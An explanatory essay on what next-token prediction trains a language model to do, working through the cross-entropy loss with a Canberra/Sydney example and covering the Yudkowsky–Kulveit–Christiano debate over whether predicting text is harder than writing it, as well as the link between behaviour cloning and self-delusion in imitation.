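# Next-token prediction: predicting text, imitating its writers, and stating what is true

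## What next-token prediction trains a model to do

A language model is a statistical model of text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and it can use these probabilities to score or write whole passages. Researchers have built such models since the late 1980s, according to *Large Language Models* (2023), and the systems behind today's chatbots begin their training on the same task at a far larger scale. Researchers disagree about what this training produces. Some think that a good enough predictor of text must work out who is writing, what they are writing about, and how the thing described behaves. Others think the training produces an imitator of the people who wrote the text. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is close to a third view, that it produces a system whose sentences are plausible but not grounded in fact. Judging between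 these views requires knowing exactly what is scored during training.

### Tokens, corpus and base model

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word such as "ing", a punctuation mark or a space (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026). Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, 2026). Developers choose how to split text into tokens, so the same text can have different token counts. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer lets some tokens span several words. The model's training text comes to 12.5 trillion tokens with that tokenizer, but more than 15 trillion with any of the others compared. Losses per token are therefore comparable only between models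 that split text the same way.

The corpus is the collection of documents that a model learns from. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the two models of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. Developers often don't disclose what is in the corpus, even when they release the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), as *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) points out. A small research corpus of 60 billion tokens, described in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), gives some idea of the mixture: 40.2% filtered web pages, 11.9% Reddit, 8.8% news, 8.1% books and 6.0% Wikipedia. Training gives every token in the mixture the same weight, whether it comes from a forum thread or an encyclopedia.

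Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of the corpus and gives probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that came next a little more probable. Developers filter the corpus for quality beforehand, but nobody labels its sentences as true or false. Pretraining produces a base model. All later training, such as training on chosen answers or with rewards, is called post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that base training took about 47 of 56 days for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the smaller Olmo model's token counts as 5.93 trillion in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, less than one per cent as many.

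The boundary between the stages is somewhat blurred. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into a later part of base training. DeepSeek adds a second loss for predicting further ahead than the next token, with a weight of 0.3 for most of the run, though the next-token loss is still the main term.

### The loss and its lowest point

The cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, and so on:

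L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log₂ q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here q is the model's probability, and the sum runs over every position t. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability ½ adds one bit, one with probability 1/1,000 adds about ten bits, and one with probability 0 makes the sum infinite. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a lower loss means that the model gives the corpus a higher probability. Cross-entropy is also the expected number of bits needed to encode the text with the code that best suits the model's probabilities, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains.

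Now fix a context c, say a particular opening phrase, and let p(w | c) be the share of cases in which the corpus continues c with token w. The model's average loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ p(w | c) log₂ q(w | c) = −Σ p(w | c) log₂ p(w | c) + Σ p(w | c) log₂ [p(w | c) / q(w | c)]

loss = entropy of the corpus + KL divergence between corpus and model

The entropy depends only on the corpus. It exists because a writer can continue a text in many ways, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) concludes that no model can achieve a loss below it on a large corpus. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative. To see why, note that for any positive z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. If we set z = q/p and average over p, the average of ln(q/p) is at most Σq − Σp,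 which is at most zero. So the average of ln(p/q), which is the KL divergence, is at least zero, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token.

The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies in each context. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states this as a proposition, but notes that limits of data, model and optimization keep a real model from reaching this minimum. An observer can't tell from the loss alone how far off the model is, because the loss is the sum of the two parts.

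### The capital of Australia

Suppose that 100 writers have each written a sentence beginning "The capital of Australia is". Eighty of them continued with Canberra, which is correct, and 20 with Sydney. (Assume for simplicity that each name is one token.) Three models give these losses, in bits:

| Probability on Canberra / Sydney | Loss where the writer put Canberra | Loss where the writer put Sydney | Average over the 100 |
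|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.322 | 2.322 | 0.722 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.014 | 6.644 | 1.340 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The loss of 0.722 bits is the entropy of the writers' answers, so the model that matches them has a KL divergence of zero. The model with 0.99 on Canberra is more truthful, but its average loss is 0.618 bits higher. Compared with the matching model, it gains about 0.3 bits on each of the 80 correct sentences and loses more than 4 on each of the 20 false ones. Even a model that gives the two cities equal probability has a lower loss than the 0.99 model. The 0.99 model would do better than the model with 0.8 on Canberra only if more than about 93 of the 100 writers had put Canberra. A model that gave Canberra a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss after the first Sydney.

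This arithmetic describes an ideal minimum, and a trained network might behave differently. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a case close to the example. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduces frequencies should put half of the probability on the correct version. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters put 59.0% there. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and was closer to half when he compared only solutions of equal length. Sydney looks more like the result of a false rule than a random slip, since "name the biggest city" would produce it. I would not rely heavily on this study, because it is a single-author preprint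 on very small models. With a false rule of a different design, the largest of these models also favored the correct answer somewhat (55.6%), for reasons Krestnikov cannot fully explain. Still, the study gives no sign that the loss by itself removes a consistent error.

### What the rest of the page adds

These frequencies depend on the context, which is all the preceding text. Suppose 50 of the 100 writers were compiling atlases and all wrote Canberra, while the other 50 were posting on a careless forum, where 30 wrote Canberra and 20 wrote Sydney. The total is still 80 to 20. If the preceding text makes clear which kind of document it is, the best probabilities for Canberra and Sydney are 1 and 0 in the atlas and 0.6 and 0.4 on the forum. Using these probabilities lowers the average loss from 0.722 to 0.485 bits per sentence, so training pushes the model to learn to tell an atlas from a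 forum. If the kind of document is uncertain, the best prediction is an average weighted by how likely each kind is. For example, if the wording makes an atlas nine times as likely as a forum, the probability of Canberra should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.

The kind of document is a latent variable here, meaning a fact that shapes the text without being stated in it. Kong and colleagues base their mathematical model of text on the same idea. In their model, each document has a hidden context that changes how likely each possible next word is. For example, "beer" is more likely to follow "ordered a" if the story is about friends in a bar.

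In the atlas, the lower loss comes with a more truthful model, but on the forum it comes with a less truthful one, because the probability of Sydney has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4.

Kong and colleagues give the classical estimate of frequency, which is to count how often a run of tokens occurs and how often w follows it. This works poorly for long contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible runs of five tokens, but DeepSeek's corpus has only some 3 × 10¹³ tokens. Most long runs occur once or never, so a model has to generalize from similar ones, and p is better understood as the distribution that the writers' text comes from than as a count. A model can generalize wrongly. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, imagine a corpus where "Brand A shoes are red" appears a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model trained on it may learn to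 put "red" after "shoes are" whatever the brand. Its prediction for Brand B would then match neither the actual colour of the shoes nor the text of the corpus.

### Probabilities and sampled text

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. This process is called sampling, and a model that generates a sequence one element at a time, each conditioned on those before it, is called autoregressive.

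The text a model produces depends on how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Sampled 100 times, the 0.8/0.2 model will write Canberra about 80 times and Sydney about 20, much as the writers did. If the program always takes the most probable token, it will write Canberra every time. The model and its loss are the same in both cases, but here only sampling produces false answers. If 60 of the writers had put Sydney, always taking the most probable token would have made every answer false. A single false answer is therefore weak evidence about the model's probabilities.

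However, repeated prediction determines a distribution over whole passages, and *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) measures a model by the distance between that distribution and the true one. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a strong result of this kind for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one in current use. It shows that a network that optimizes next-token prediction can write passages that no test of bounded complexity can tell from real ones by examining a limited stretch of text. The guarantee covers errors too, since a model that never wrote Sydney would be easy to tell from the 100 writers.

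*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) compares the entropy of a model's own text with its loss on human text. For an accurate model, the two should be nearly equal. In the Australian case, both are 0.722 bits for the 0.8/0.2 model, while the 0.99/0.01 model's text has an entropy of 0.081 bits and its loss is 1.340 bits. By this standard, the more truthful model is badly overconfident about what people write.

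### Three things that "predicting the next word" can mean

A poster on the forum believes that Sydney is Australia's capital and is about to type that. A system might aim at any of three targets.

The model might aim to predict what comes next in the text, which is what the loss scores. A system with this aim is a predictor. Here the next word will be Sydney, but the text so far doesn't show what this poster believes, so the best available forecast is still 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney.

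The system might be an imitator, which aims to say what this writer would say. Its output passes if the writer would have produced it, and this test doesn't involve probabilities. "Sydney" passes for this writer, and either city would pass for a forum poster in general.

The model might instead aim to state what is true. It would then give Canberra as Australia's capital both in the atlas and on the forum, whatever anyone wrote.

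For ordinary sentences, predicting the text, imitating its writer and stating what is true give the same result, so people move from one to another without noticing. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) separates prediction from stating what is true, using the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Shanahan argues that someone who types this into a model is asking which words are likely to follow it in the body of public text. "Neil Armstrong" answers that question in the same way that "little star" answers "Twinkle twinkle" and "the Shire" answers a prompt about where Frodo went home to. Of these answers, only "Neil Armstrong" concerns the real world, and it does so only for a human reader.

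Shanahan is right about the objective. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point formally. It defines correctness by a set of valid answers that is independent of the model's probabilities, and notes that correctness is "not explicitly optimized" in pretraining. But Shanahan also claims that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot be sensitive to truth at all, which does not follow from the loss formula. A network may learn a distinction that the loss does not score directly if doing so helps reduce the loss, so whether models internally distinguish true statements from false ones is an empirical question.

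Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also had models reason through school mathematics problems and tracked, step by step, whether the correct answer became more probable as the model's uncertainty about its answer fell. For the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.315, meaning that the correct answer tended to become less probable as the model grew more certain. For the post-trained version, it was +0.755. The correlation for Google's Gemma-2-9B was −0.297 before post-training and +0.641 after. But base models don't always show a negative correlation, since the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B scored +0.783. The mathematics is the same for all of these models, so the difference must lie in what they learned from their data and how well they learned it.

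The question of what next-token prediction trains a model to do is first about base models, which hardly anyone talks to. A base model doesn't hold a conversation unless something sets the scene. Shanahan describes a hidden opening that presents the text as a dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable AI, so that a helpful answer becomes the likely continuation. Deployed assistants have also had post-training. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate specialists from its base model, first on selected examples and then with rewards, and then merged them into one model. If an assistant corrects a user who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the correction may come from pretraining, post-training or both, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

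## Whether predicting text is harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in April 2023 that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He was trying to refute the idea that language models can become at best as able as the people who wrote their training text, which may seem to follow because people wrote nearly all of the text that early models learned from. Yudkowsky (2023), *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the Internet. He thinks this task can require more intelligence than even the smartest of the text's writers had. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* restated the argument in 2026, and *Implications Of Predicting The Next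 Token*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, links to Yudkowsky's post.

### Lines that are easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky's clearest case is a web page that lists the product of two primes and then the primes. One line might read 8633, 89, 97. Whoever compiled the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model predicts the line from left to right, so it has to factor 8633 to predict the next two numbers.

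The loss formula shows how much this ability lowers the loss. Suppose the primes have ten digits each and appear in random order. There are about 400 million such primes. A model that cannot factor the product and spreads its probability evenly over all of them loses about 28.6 bits on the first prime. A model that can factor has two candidates left and loses one bit. Neither model loses anything on the second prime if both can divide. The entropy of the line after the product is therefore one bit, and the other 27.6 bits of the first model's loss are KL divergence, the part that a better model can remove. If the page gave the primes first and the product last, multiplication would be enough. Yudkowsky uses the list to show that no law caps the intelligence a predictor needs at the writer's level. He doesn't expect GPTs to factor large numbers.

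Text that contains hashes can also be harder to predict than to write. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Computing the string is quick, but working back from it to the text should be practically impossible. Anyone can write a page that gives each hash before the text it came from. To predict the text from its hash, a model would have to break the function, unless the text is short or common enough to guess.

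The hash example also shows how next-token prediction differs from training a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network, the generator, produces examples and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. Even if the discriminator can compute hashes, the generator can fool it by picking any plaintext, hashing it and writing the hash before the plaintext. But a predictor given the hash has to assign a high probability to the plaintext that actually follows. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting a particular thing generally takes more intelligence than producing a realistic thing of the same kind, and that GPTs therefore train on a much harder task than GANs.

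Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, qualified this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that if the generator has to continue a given text in a way that looks human, its task is even harder than next-token prediction. The hash example suggests why, since a generator given a hash must also find a plaintext that fits it and commit to one answer, while a predictor can spread its probability over many candidates and incur a limited loss. The GAN's task is easy in Yudkowsky's example because the GAN chooses the hash itself.

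### Text that records the world

Scientists write the results section of a paper after they have run the experiment. A model given only the text up to the end of the methods section has to forecast the outcome. News reports are similar, and Yudkowsky suggests that perhaps no human is smart enough to predict the next event in some of them.

AGI Friday gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors are writing case notes on a disease that nobody understands. One doctor records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. A weak model can guess "fever" because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. To do better across many such notes, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors did not have.

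How much better the model could do depends on what the notes contain. If the fever depends on a strain of virus that nothing in the notes indicates, the uncertainty is part of the entropy, and a more intelligent model would have the same loss. The example supports Yudkowsky when the notes contain enough information to predict the outcome but the doctors have not worked out how to predict it.

Yudkowsky supports these cases with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist. In Yudkowsky's version, learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. This looks like a paraphrase. The closest match is a conversation at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2023, which Miessler's *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* (2026) quotes at length. There Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and said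 that a network which compresses text really well learns some representation of the process that produced it. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he similarly said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. The podcast Clearer Thinking (2022) had already interviewed him about the connection between prediction and comprehension.

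Patel asked whether next-token prediction could do more than match human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the model might work out the answer from what it has learned about ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

This goes further than Yudkowsky's cases. In a list of primes or a results section, the right answer appears in the text, so the loss can penalize a model that gets it wrong. The corpus doesn't contain the words of Sutskever's imaginary person, so a model could have an excellent loss on all of it and still be wrong about what that person would say.

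### Errors, revisions and invented words

A forum poster who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia makes the mistake without effort. To predict that this poster will make it and the next one won't, a model has to infer something about what each believes. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress playing someone she knows well. She guesses which errors the person would make and performs them on stage without becoming as error-prone as that person.

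Jan Kulveit wrote the most detailed criticism in the comments. His *Predictive Minds* (2023), from the same year, describes language models as an unusual case of active inference, a theory on which minds work by reducing errors in their predictions. He divides a person's errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that produces it. Predicting a random error is like predicting lottery numbers, and a system with limited resources would waste them by trying. Krestnikov's small models roughly fit this division, since they favored correct solutions mainly when the errors were random. A model that predicts errors by applying the false rule behind them is closer to an imitator than Yudkowsky's actress is.

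Writers can also revise a text over hours or days, while a model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky puts at about 200 steps for GPT-4. His example is a rap battle that a human can write in an hour but the model has to predict on the fly. Kulveit replies that people can rap on the fly too. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that the model's computation at earlier words can be useful at later ones, and that training rewards this, so a model can prepare for a rhyme several words in advance. But this earlier computation doesn't increase the number of layers that the input passes through before each prediction.

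The same fact can support a pessimistic conclusion about what models learn. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *Process vs. Product* argues that models of the GPT-4 generation are badly suited to complex work because they learn from finished books, without the writing and editing behind them. On this view, the missing drafts make the text hard to predict and also deprive the model of examples of how to produce it. This argument and Yudkowsky's can both be true, since his is about how hard the task is rather than how much the corpus helps with it.

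In Yudkowsky's last case, someone who is asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word is 2.3 bits, compared with about 20 bits if a million invented words had seemed equally likely. The speaker didn't have to work anything out, since any made-up word would have been a human output.

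Yudkowsky says that GPTs are not at this level. Kulveit argues that a mind that could do this is so far beyond any system limited by data and computation that readers can learn nothing about GPTs from it. A sensible bounded predictor given a list of random words would give up on the details and use its capacity elsewhere. The example does show that producing an arbitrary word takes less ability than predicting it. However, if the speaker's choice left no trace in anything the model can read, the 20 bits are entropy, so training has no predictive skill to reward.

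### No cap at human ability

Kulveit and Christiano both accept Yudkowsky's main conclusion that next-token prediction continues to reward ability beyond the human level. A system as able as any writer could still lower its loss by getting better at factoring numbers, predicting the results of experiments or guessing who is writing.

Another commenter, titotal, was less convinced, and imagined a future GPT trained on every human chess game but on no games by computers. In titotal's view, it would learn to model how a player like Magnus Carlsen thinks, and the chess program Stockfish, which is built to play well, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi answered that text often gives an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner first, a user can write "This is a game which white wins" and ask for the moves. He thinks a good enough predictor could then play at a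 superhuman level.

The rule for conditional probabilities makes it possible to see what this prompt would do to a perfect predictor:

P(move | position, White wins) = P(move | position) × P(White wins | position, move) / P(White wins | position)

Suppose human players choose a strong move half the time and a weak move the other half. White wins 60% of games after the strong move and 20% after the weak one, or 40% overall. If the prompt says that White won, the probability of the strong move rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the prompt produces better moves than the average player makes. But the predictor still chooses among moves that humans make, and it weights them by how often they win against humans, who blunder. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee play at Stockfish's level. Yudkowsky's conclusion about prediction still stands after this exchange, but titotal makes a good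 point that a lower loss on human games is not the same as winning more of them.

### "Harder than being an actual human"

Yudkowsky ends by calling it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human. Because the task is both different and harder, he adds, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking like humans.

Kulveit calls this clearly wrong. He argues that brains, among other things, predict what the senses will deliver, and that with unlimited resources this task is about as hard as predicting the Internet. He mentions a friend who analysed collision data for the discovery of the Higgs boson, and whose brain needed a predictive model of what huge numbers of particle collisions produce.

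In the thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a narrower claim, that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit answered that the comparison still looked like a type error, because "predict the next word" is a task that a system can keep getting better at without end, while "being an actual human" is a level of performance. A fair comparison needs a task and a level on each side, and Kulveit tried two. Predicting the signals in the retina well enough to function as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting the Internet almost perfectly, but this isn't very informative. If the level on the text side is GPT-4's actual performance, neither task is clearly harder, because humans would fail at GPT-4's task and GPT-4 would fail at theirs. Failing at something that another system can do also doesn't show lower ability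 in general. For example, a person can't remember a random 50,000-digit number, but a phone can store one.

Yudkowsky then said he had been answering the argument that AIs can't become smarter than human text because they learn to imitate it. He agreed that, if one ignores how well humans perform them, the tasks humans evolved to solve are not easier in principle than predicting text, but he had not thought his post said they were. Kulveit accepted the reply to the imitation argument but still held that the post does not validly justify it.

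In a later LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter reads the claim as saying that the task is harder than performing it as well as a human does, and notes that this is true of practically all tasks, including chess and computing the digits of pi. A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's confirms this reading. On this reading, the claim is true, and it is enough to answer people who think that human text caps what a model can learn, but it does not distinguish predicting text from other tasks. It also does little to support the prediction that GPTs will think differently from humans, because, as a reviewer in the same discussion observes, that would depend on whether the task is different, not on whether it is harder. The reviewer prefers *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post that answers no without making the disputed comparison.

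Christiano agrees that a perfect loss on GPT-4's task would take far more than human ability. His objection is that reaching the loss GPT-4 actually reached is probably much easier than performing the human task at a human level. He illustrates this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's encrypted move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that plays at random wins a third of its games. If a trained program also wins a third, the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence of what it has learned.

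### From the training task to the trained system

Yudkowsky's cases are all about the training task, but his title and last sentence are about what GPTs are. The LessWrong reviewer also objects to this. The post supports the true claim that GPTs are trained on a prediction task, but "GPTs are predictors" is a claim about the trained system and needs its own evidence. Yudkowsky also rejects the view that GPTs are simulators, which holds that a model can simulate many kinds of writer without being any of them.

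In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who dismiss AIs as "just" next-token predictors by distinguishing the task a system is trained on from the system itself. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensations and correcting itself. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but after learning it, the child simply adds. Alexander argues that next-token prediction shaped the model in the same way. This doesn't mean that the model's internal computation is about which token tends to follow which.

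His one detailed example from inside a model is a study by Anthropic researchers of how their model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. Using a separate dimension for every possible count would take around 100 dimensions, and a single number that grows with the count would be too imprecise. The researchers found that Claude represents the count on a helix-like curve in six dimensions and compares it with the line's full length by what amounts to a rotation, a mechanism nobody could have inferred from the loss formula.

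Still, the model uses the helix to predict a token, and does so well. The helix shows that a predictor can contain an elaborate mechanism and need not be just a table of word frequencies. It doesn't show that the mechanisms behind other answers resemble human reasoning. Alexander writes that a model's thinking, described abstractly, "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours", but the line-break study doesn't test that. A reader on Astral Codex Ten also points out that people do more than predict when they speak, since they also generate and evaluate what they say.

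The distinction between a system and the task it was trained on matters as much for Yudkowsky's argument as for that of the people Alexander has in mind. If we can't infer from a loss formula that a model merely matches word patterns, we can't infer from it that the model thinks in an alien way either. Alexander's example of a celibate monk shows how far a system can depart from what it was selected for. Evolution selected the monk's brain for reproduction, but he uses it to decide against having children.

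Christiano asks, more specifically, whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. He proposes asking a model directly how a news story will turn out, then comparing that forecast with the one it reaches by predicting the reasoning of a person who works through the question step by step. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people worked out. Christiano expected each method to do better in some ways, since the model has picked up tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, while human reasoning steps are useful in most economically relevant work. Copying the steps would hardly matter for a perfect predictor, but he expected AI to transform the world well before models predict perfectly, so the question is an empirical one about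 each model.

### A rewarded skill may not be learned

A model may never learn to factor numbers, even if doing so would lower its loss. Kulveit compares this to people who try to predict winning lottery numbers. They have every incentive to succeed, but we can infer almost nothing from that about what they can do. What a model learns depends on its architecture, its data and how it can best use limited computation, none of which appear in the loss formula.

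A skill that improves prediction may also lower the average loss very little. Suppose that a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, about the size of DeepSeek's, contains a million lines that each give the product of two ten-digit primes, followed by its factors. A model that learned to factor these products would save 27.6 bits on each line, which is less than a millionth of a bit per token when averaged over the corpus. Almost any small improvement in predicting common words would lower the loss more. Another commenter, Ward A, points out that people care about only a small share of the tokens a model predicts. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", an examiner looks for the name of the country, but the loss gives equal weight to predicting "capital" after "the".

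So the argument works best for skills that help predict a lot of text and that a network of realistic size can learn from examples. Inferring a writer's education from a few sentences is plausibly such a skill. Breaking a hash function isn't, although it fits Yudkowsky's logic. In a dialogue about *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, the LessWrong user dxu asks whether a model would have to reach human-level intelligence internally before its output could mirror human writing. Another user, habryka, expects a model to develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, such as memorizing facts, predicting text and writing code quickly. A model could have all of these and still be worse at planning an experiment than the people whose writing it learned from.

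AGI Friday offers a small piece of evidence that models learn more than word associations. Asked how many faces each half has when a cube is cut in two, an old Llama model answered three, while a modern model answers correctly (six, if the cut is parallel to a face). But the two models were trained differently. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, thinks it fair to say that a base model behaves as a next-token predictor, but notes that current chatbots also learn from rewards for text they produced themselves. The newer model may have learned to answer correctly from that later training, in which case its answer is not evidence of what a model can learn by predicting human text.

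## Where predicting a writer and imitating a writer come apart

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act like an expert from recordings of the expert's actions. Its simplest method, behaviour cloning, has the same loss formula as pretraining, so we can't tell from the formula whether a language model is a predictor or an imitator. Predicting and imitating become different tasks when someone uses the trained model to write, especially if the corpus's writers knew things that their text doesn't show.

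### One formula with two names

A recording of a driver consists of camera images and steering movements. Behaviour cloning treats it as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the learner sees each image and has to predict what the driver did next, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain. The learner is a policy π, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. With the logarithmic loss, training looks for the policy that minimizes

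−Σₕ log π(aₕ | sₕ)

where sₕ is the situation at step h and aₕ is the expert's action in it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, apply the same formula to text. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next situation is the old text with that token added. The formula then becomes

−Σₕ log π(aₕ | a₁ … aₕ₋₁)

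This is the cross-entropy loss, apart from the base of the logarithm and the division by the number of tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore call next-token prediction a special case of behaviour cloning.

In this field, an "expert" is whoever produced the recordings, regardless of skill. Foster and colleagues allow the recordings to come from any policy, so a forum poster who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia counts as an expert.

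Imitation learning can also use other losses. The most basic version of behaviour cloning counts how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. On the careless forum, a system minimises this count by always writing Canberra, but it minimises the logarithmic loss by matching the posters' 60 to 40 split.

The two fields differ more in how they judge the result. A predictor's score depends on its probabilities for text that somebody else wrote. An imitation learner has to act for itself, and its score depends on how much worse it does than the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues connect the two with an inequality. Let r be any measure of a text's quality between 0 and 1. Then

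average r of the model's texts ≥ average r of the writers' texts − D

where D is a distance between the two distributions over whole texts. If the type of model in use can represent the writers' distribution, D shrinks towards zero as the number of training texts grows, however long the texts are. This seems to show that a good enough predictor is also a good enough imitator. However, r has to be something that one can compute from the text alone, and many of the things people want from a writer are not.

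### Treating a patient from the notes

Suppose two illnesses, A and B, are equally common and look the same. Treatment X cures only A, and treatment Y cures only B. Doctors have a test that tells the illnesses apart, so they always give the right treatment. Their notes leave out the test and the illness. Half the notes read "Gave X. Recovered." and the other half read "Gave Y. Recovered."

A perfect predictor of these notes gives each treatment a probability of ½ and then predicts recovery with certainty. Its loss is one bit per note, all from predicting the treatment. That bit is entropy, because nothing in the text shows which illness the patient has.

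Now a clinic uses the model to treat a new patient whom nobody has tested. The program samples a treatment, and it happens to be X. The model then has to predict what comes after "Gave X." In the corpus, a doctor who gave X had always seen illness A:

P(A | X) = P(X | A) × P(A) / P(X) = 1 × ½ / ½ = 1

So the model predicts recovery with certainty, which would be right if a doctor had written the note. But here X was chosen at random, regardless of the patient's illness. The patient still has illness A with probability ½, and the true chance of recovery is also ½.

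The model's notes contain the two treatments in the right proportions and always report a recovery, so D is zero and the model scores perfectly on any measure computed from the text. But half of the patients stay ill, which only someone who follows them can see.

The model also writes with the doctors' confidence. Every doctor knew which illness the patient had, so none wrote "I don't know which illness this is". A model that matches the notes gives that sentence zero probability, even though it would be true of every patient the model treats.

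Whether the model has imitated the doctors depends on what the person judging it knows. A reader who has only the note will accept it as a doctor's work, but a doctor who knows the patient has illness B will reject it, because she would have given Y. So the model can predict the notes as well as possible and still choose a different treatment from the doctor's half the time.

### When a model's own choice looks like evidence

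Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this failure in general terms and call it self-delusion. In their smallest example, an expert knows which of two boxes contains a prize and which contains a frog. A model trained on the expert's choices picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it contains the prize.

Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the outcome. If an expert who knows θ chose the action, the right prediction is

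P(o | a) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ | a)

with the sum running over the possible values of θ. If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the right prediction is

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ)

The notation do(a), from the study of causation, means that something outside the usual process set the action, so the action is not evidence about what came before it. The two formulas differ only in the last factor. For recovery after treatment X, the first gives 1 and the second gives ½. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model should treat what it observes as evidence but its own actions as interventions.

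Ortega and colleagues stress that applying this rule requires knowing what causes what. If the action came first and caused the hidden fact, the first formula would also be correct for the model's own actions. Fiction works like this. When a model invents a patient and writes that she received X, no earlier fact about her illness exists, and giving her illness A keeps the story consistent, but writing the same thing about a real patient is a mistake.

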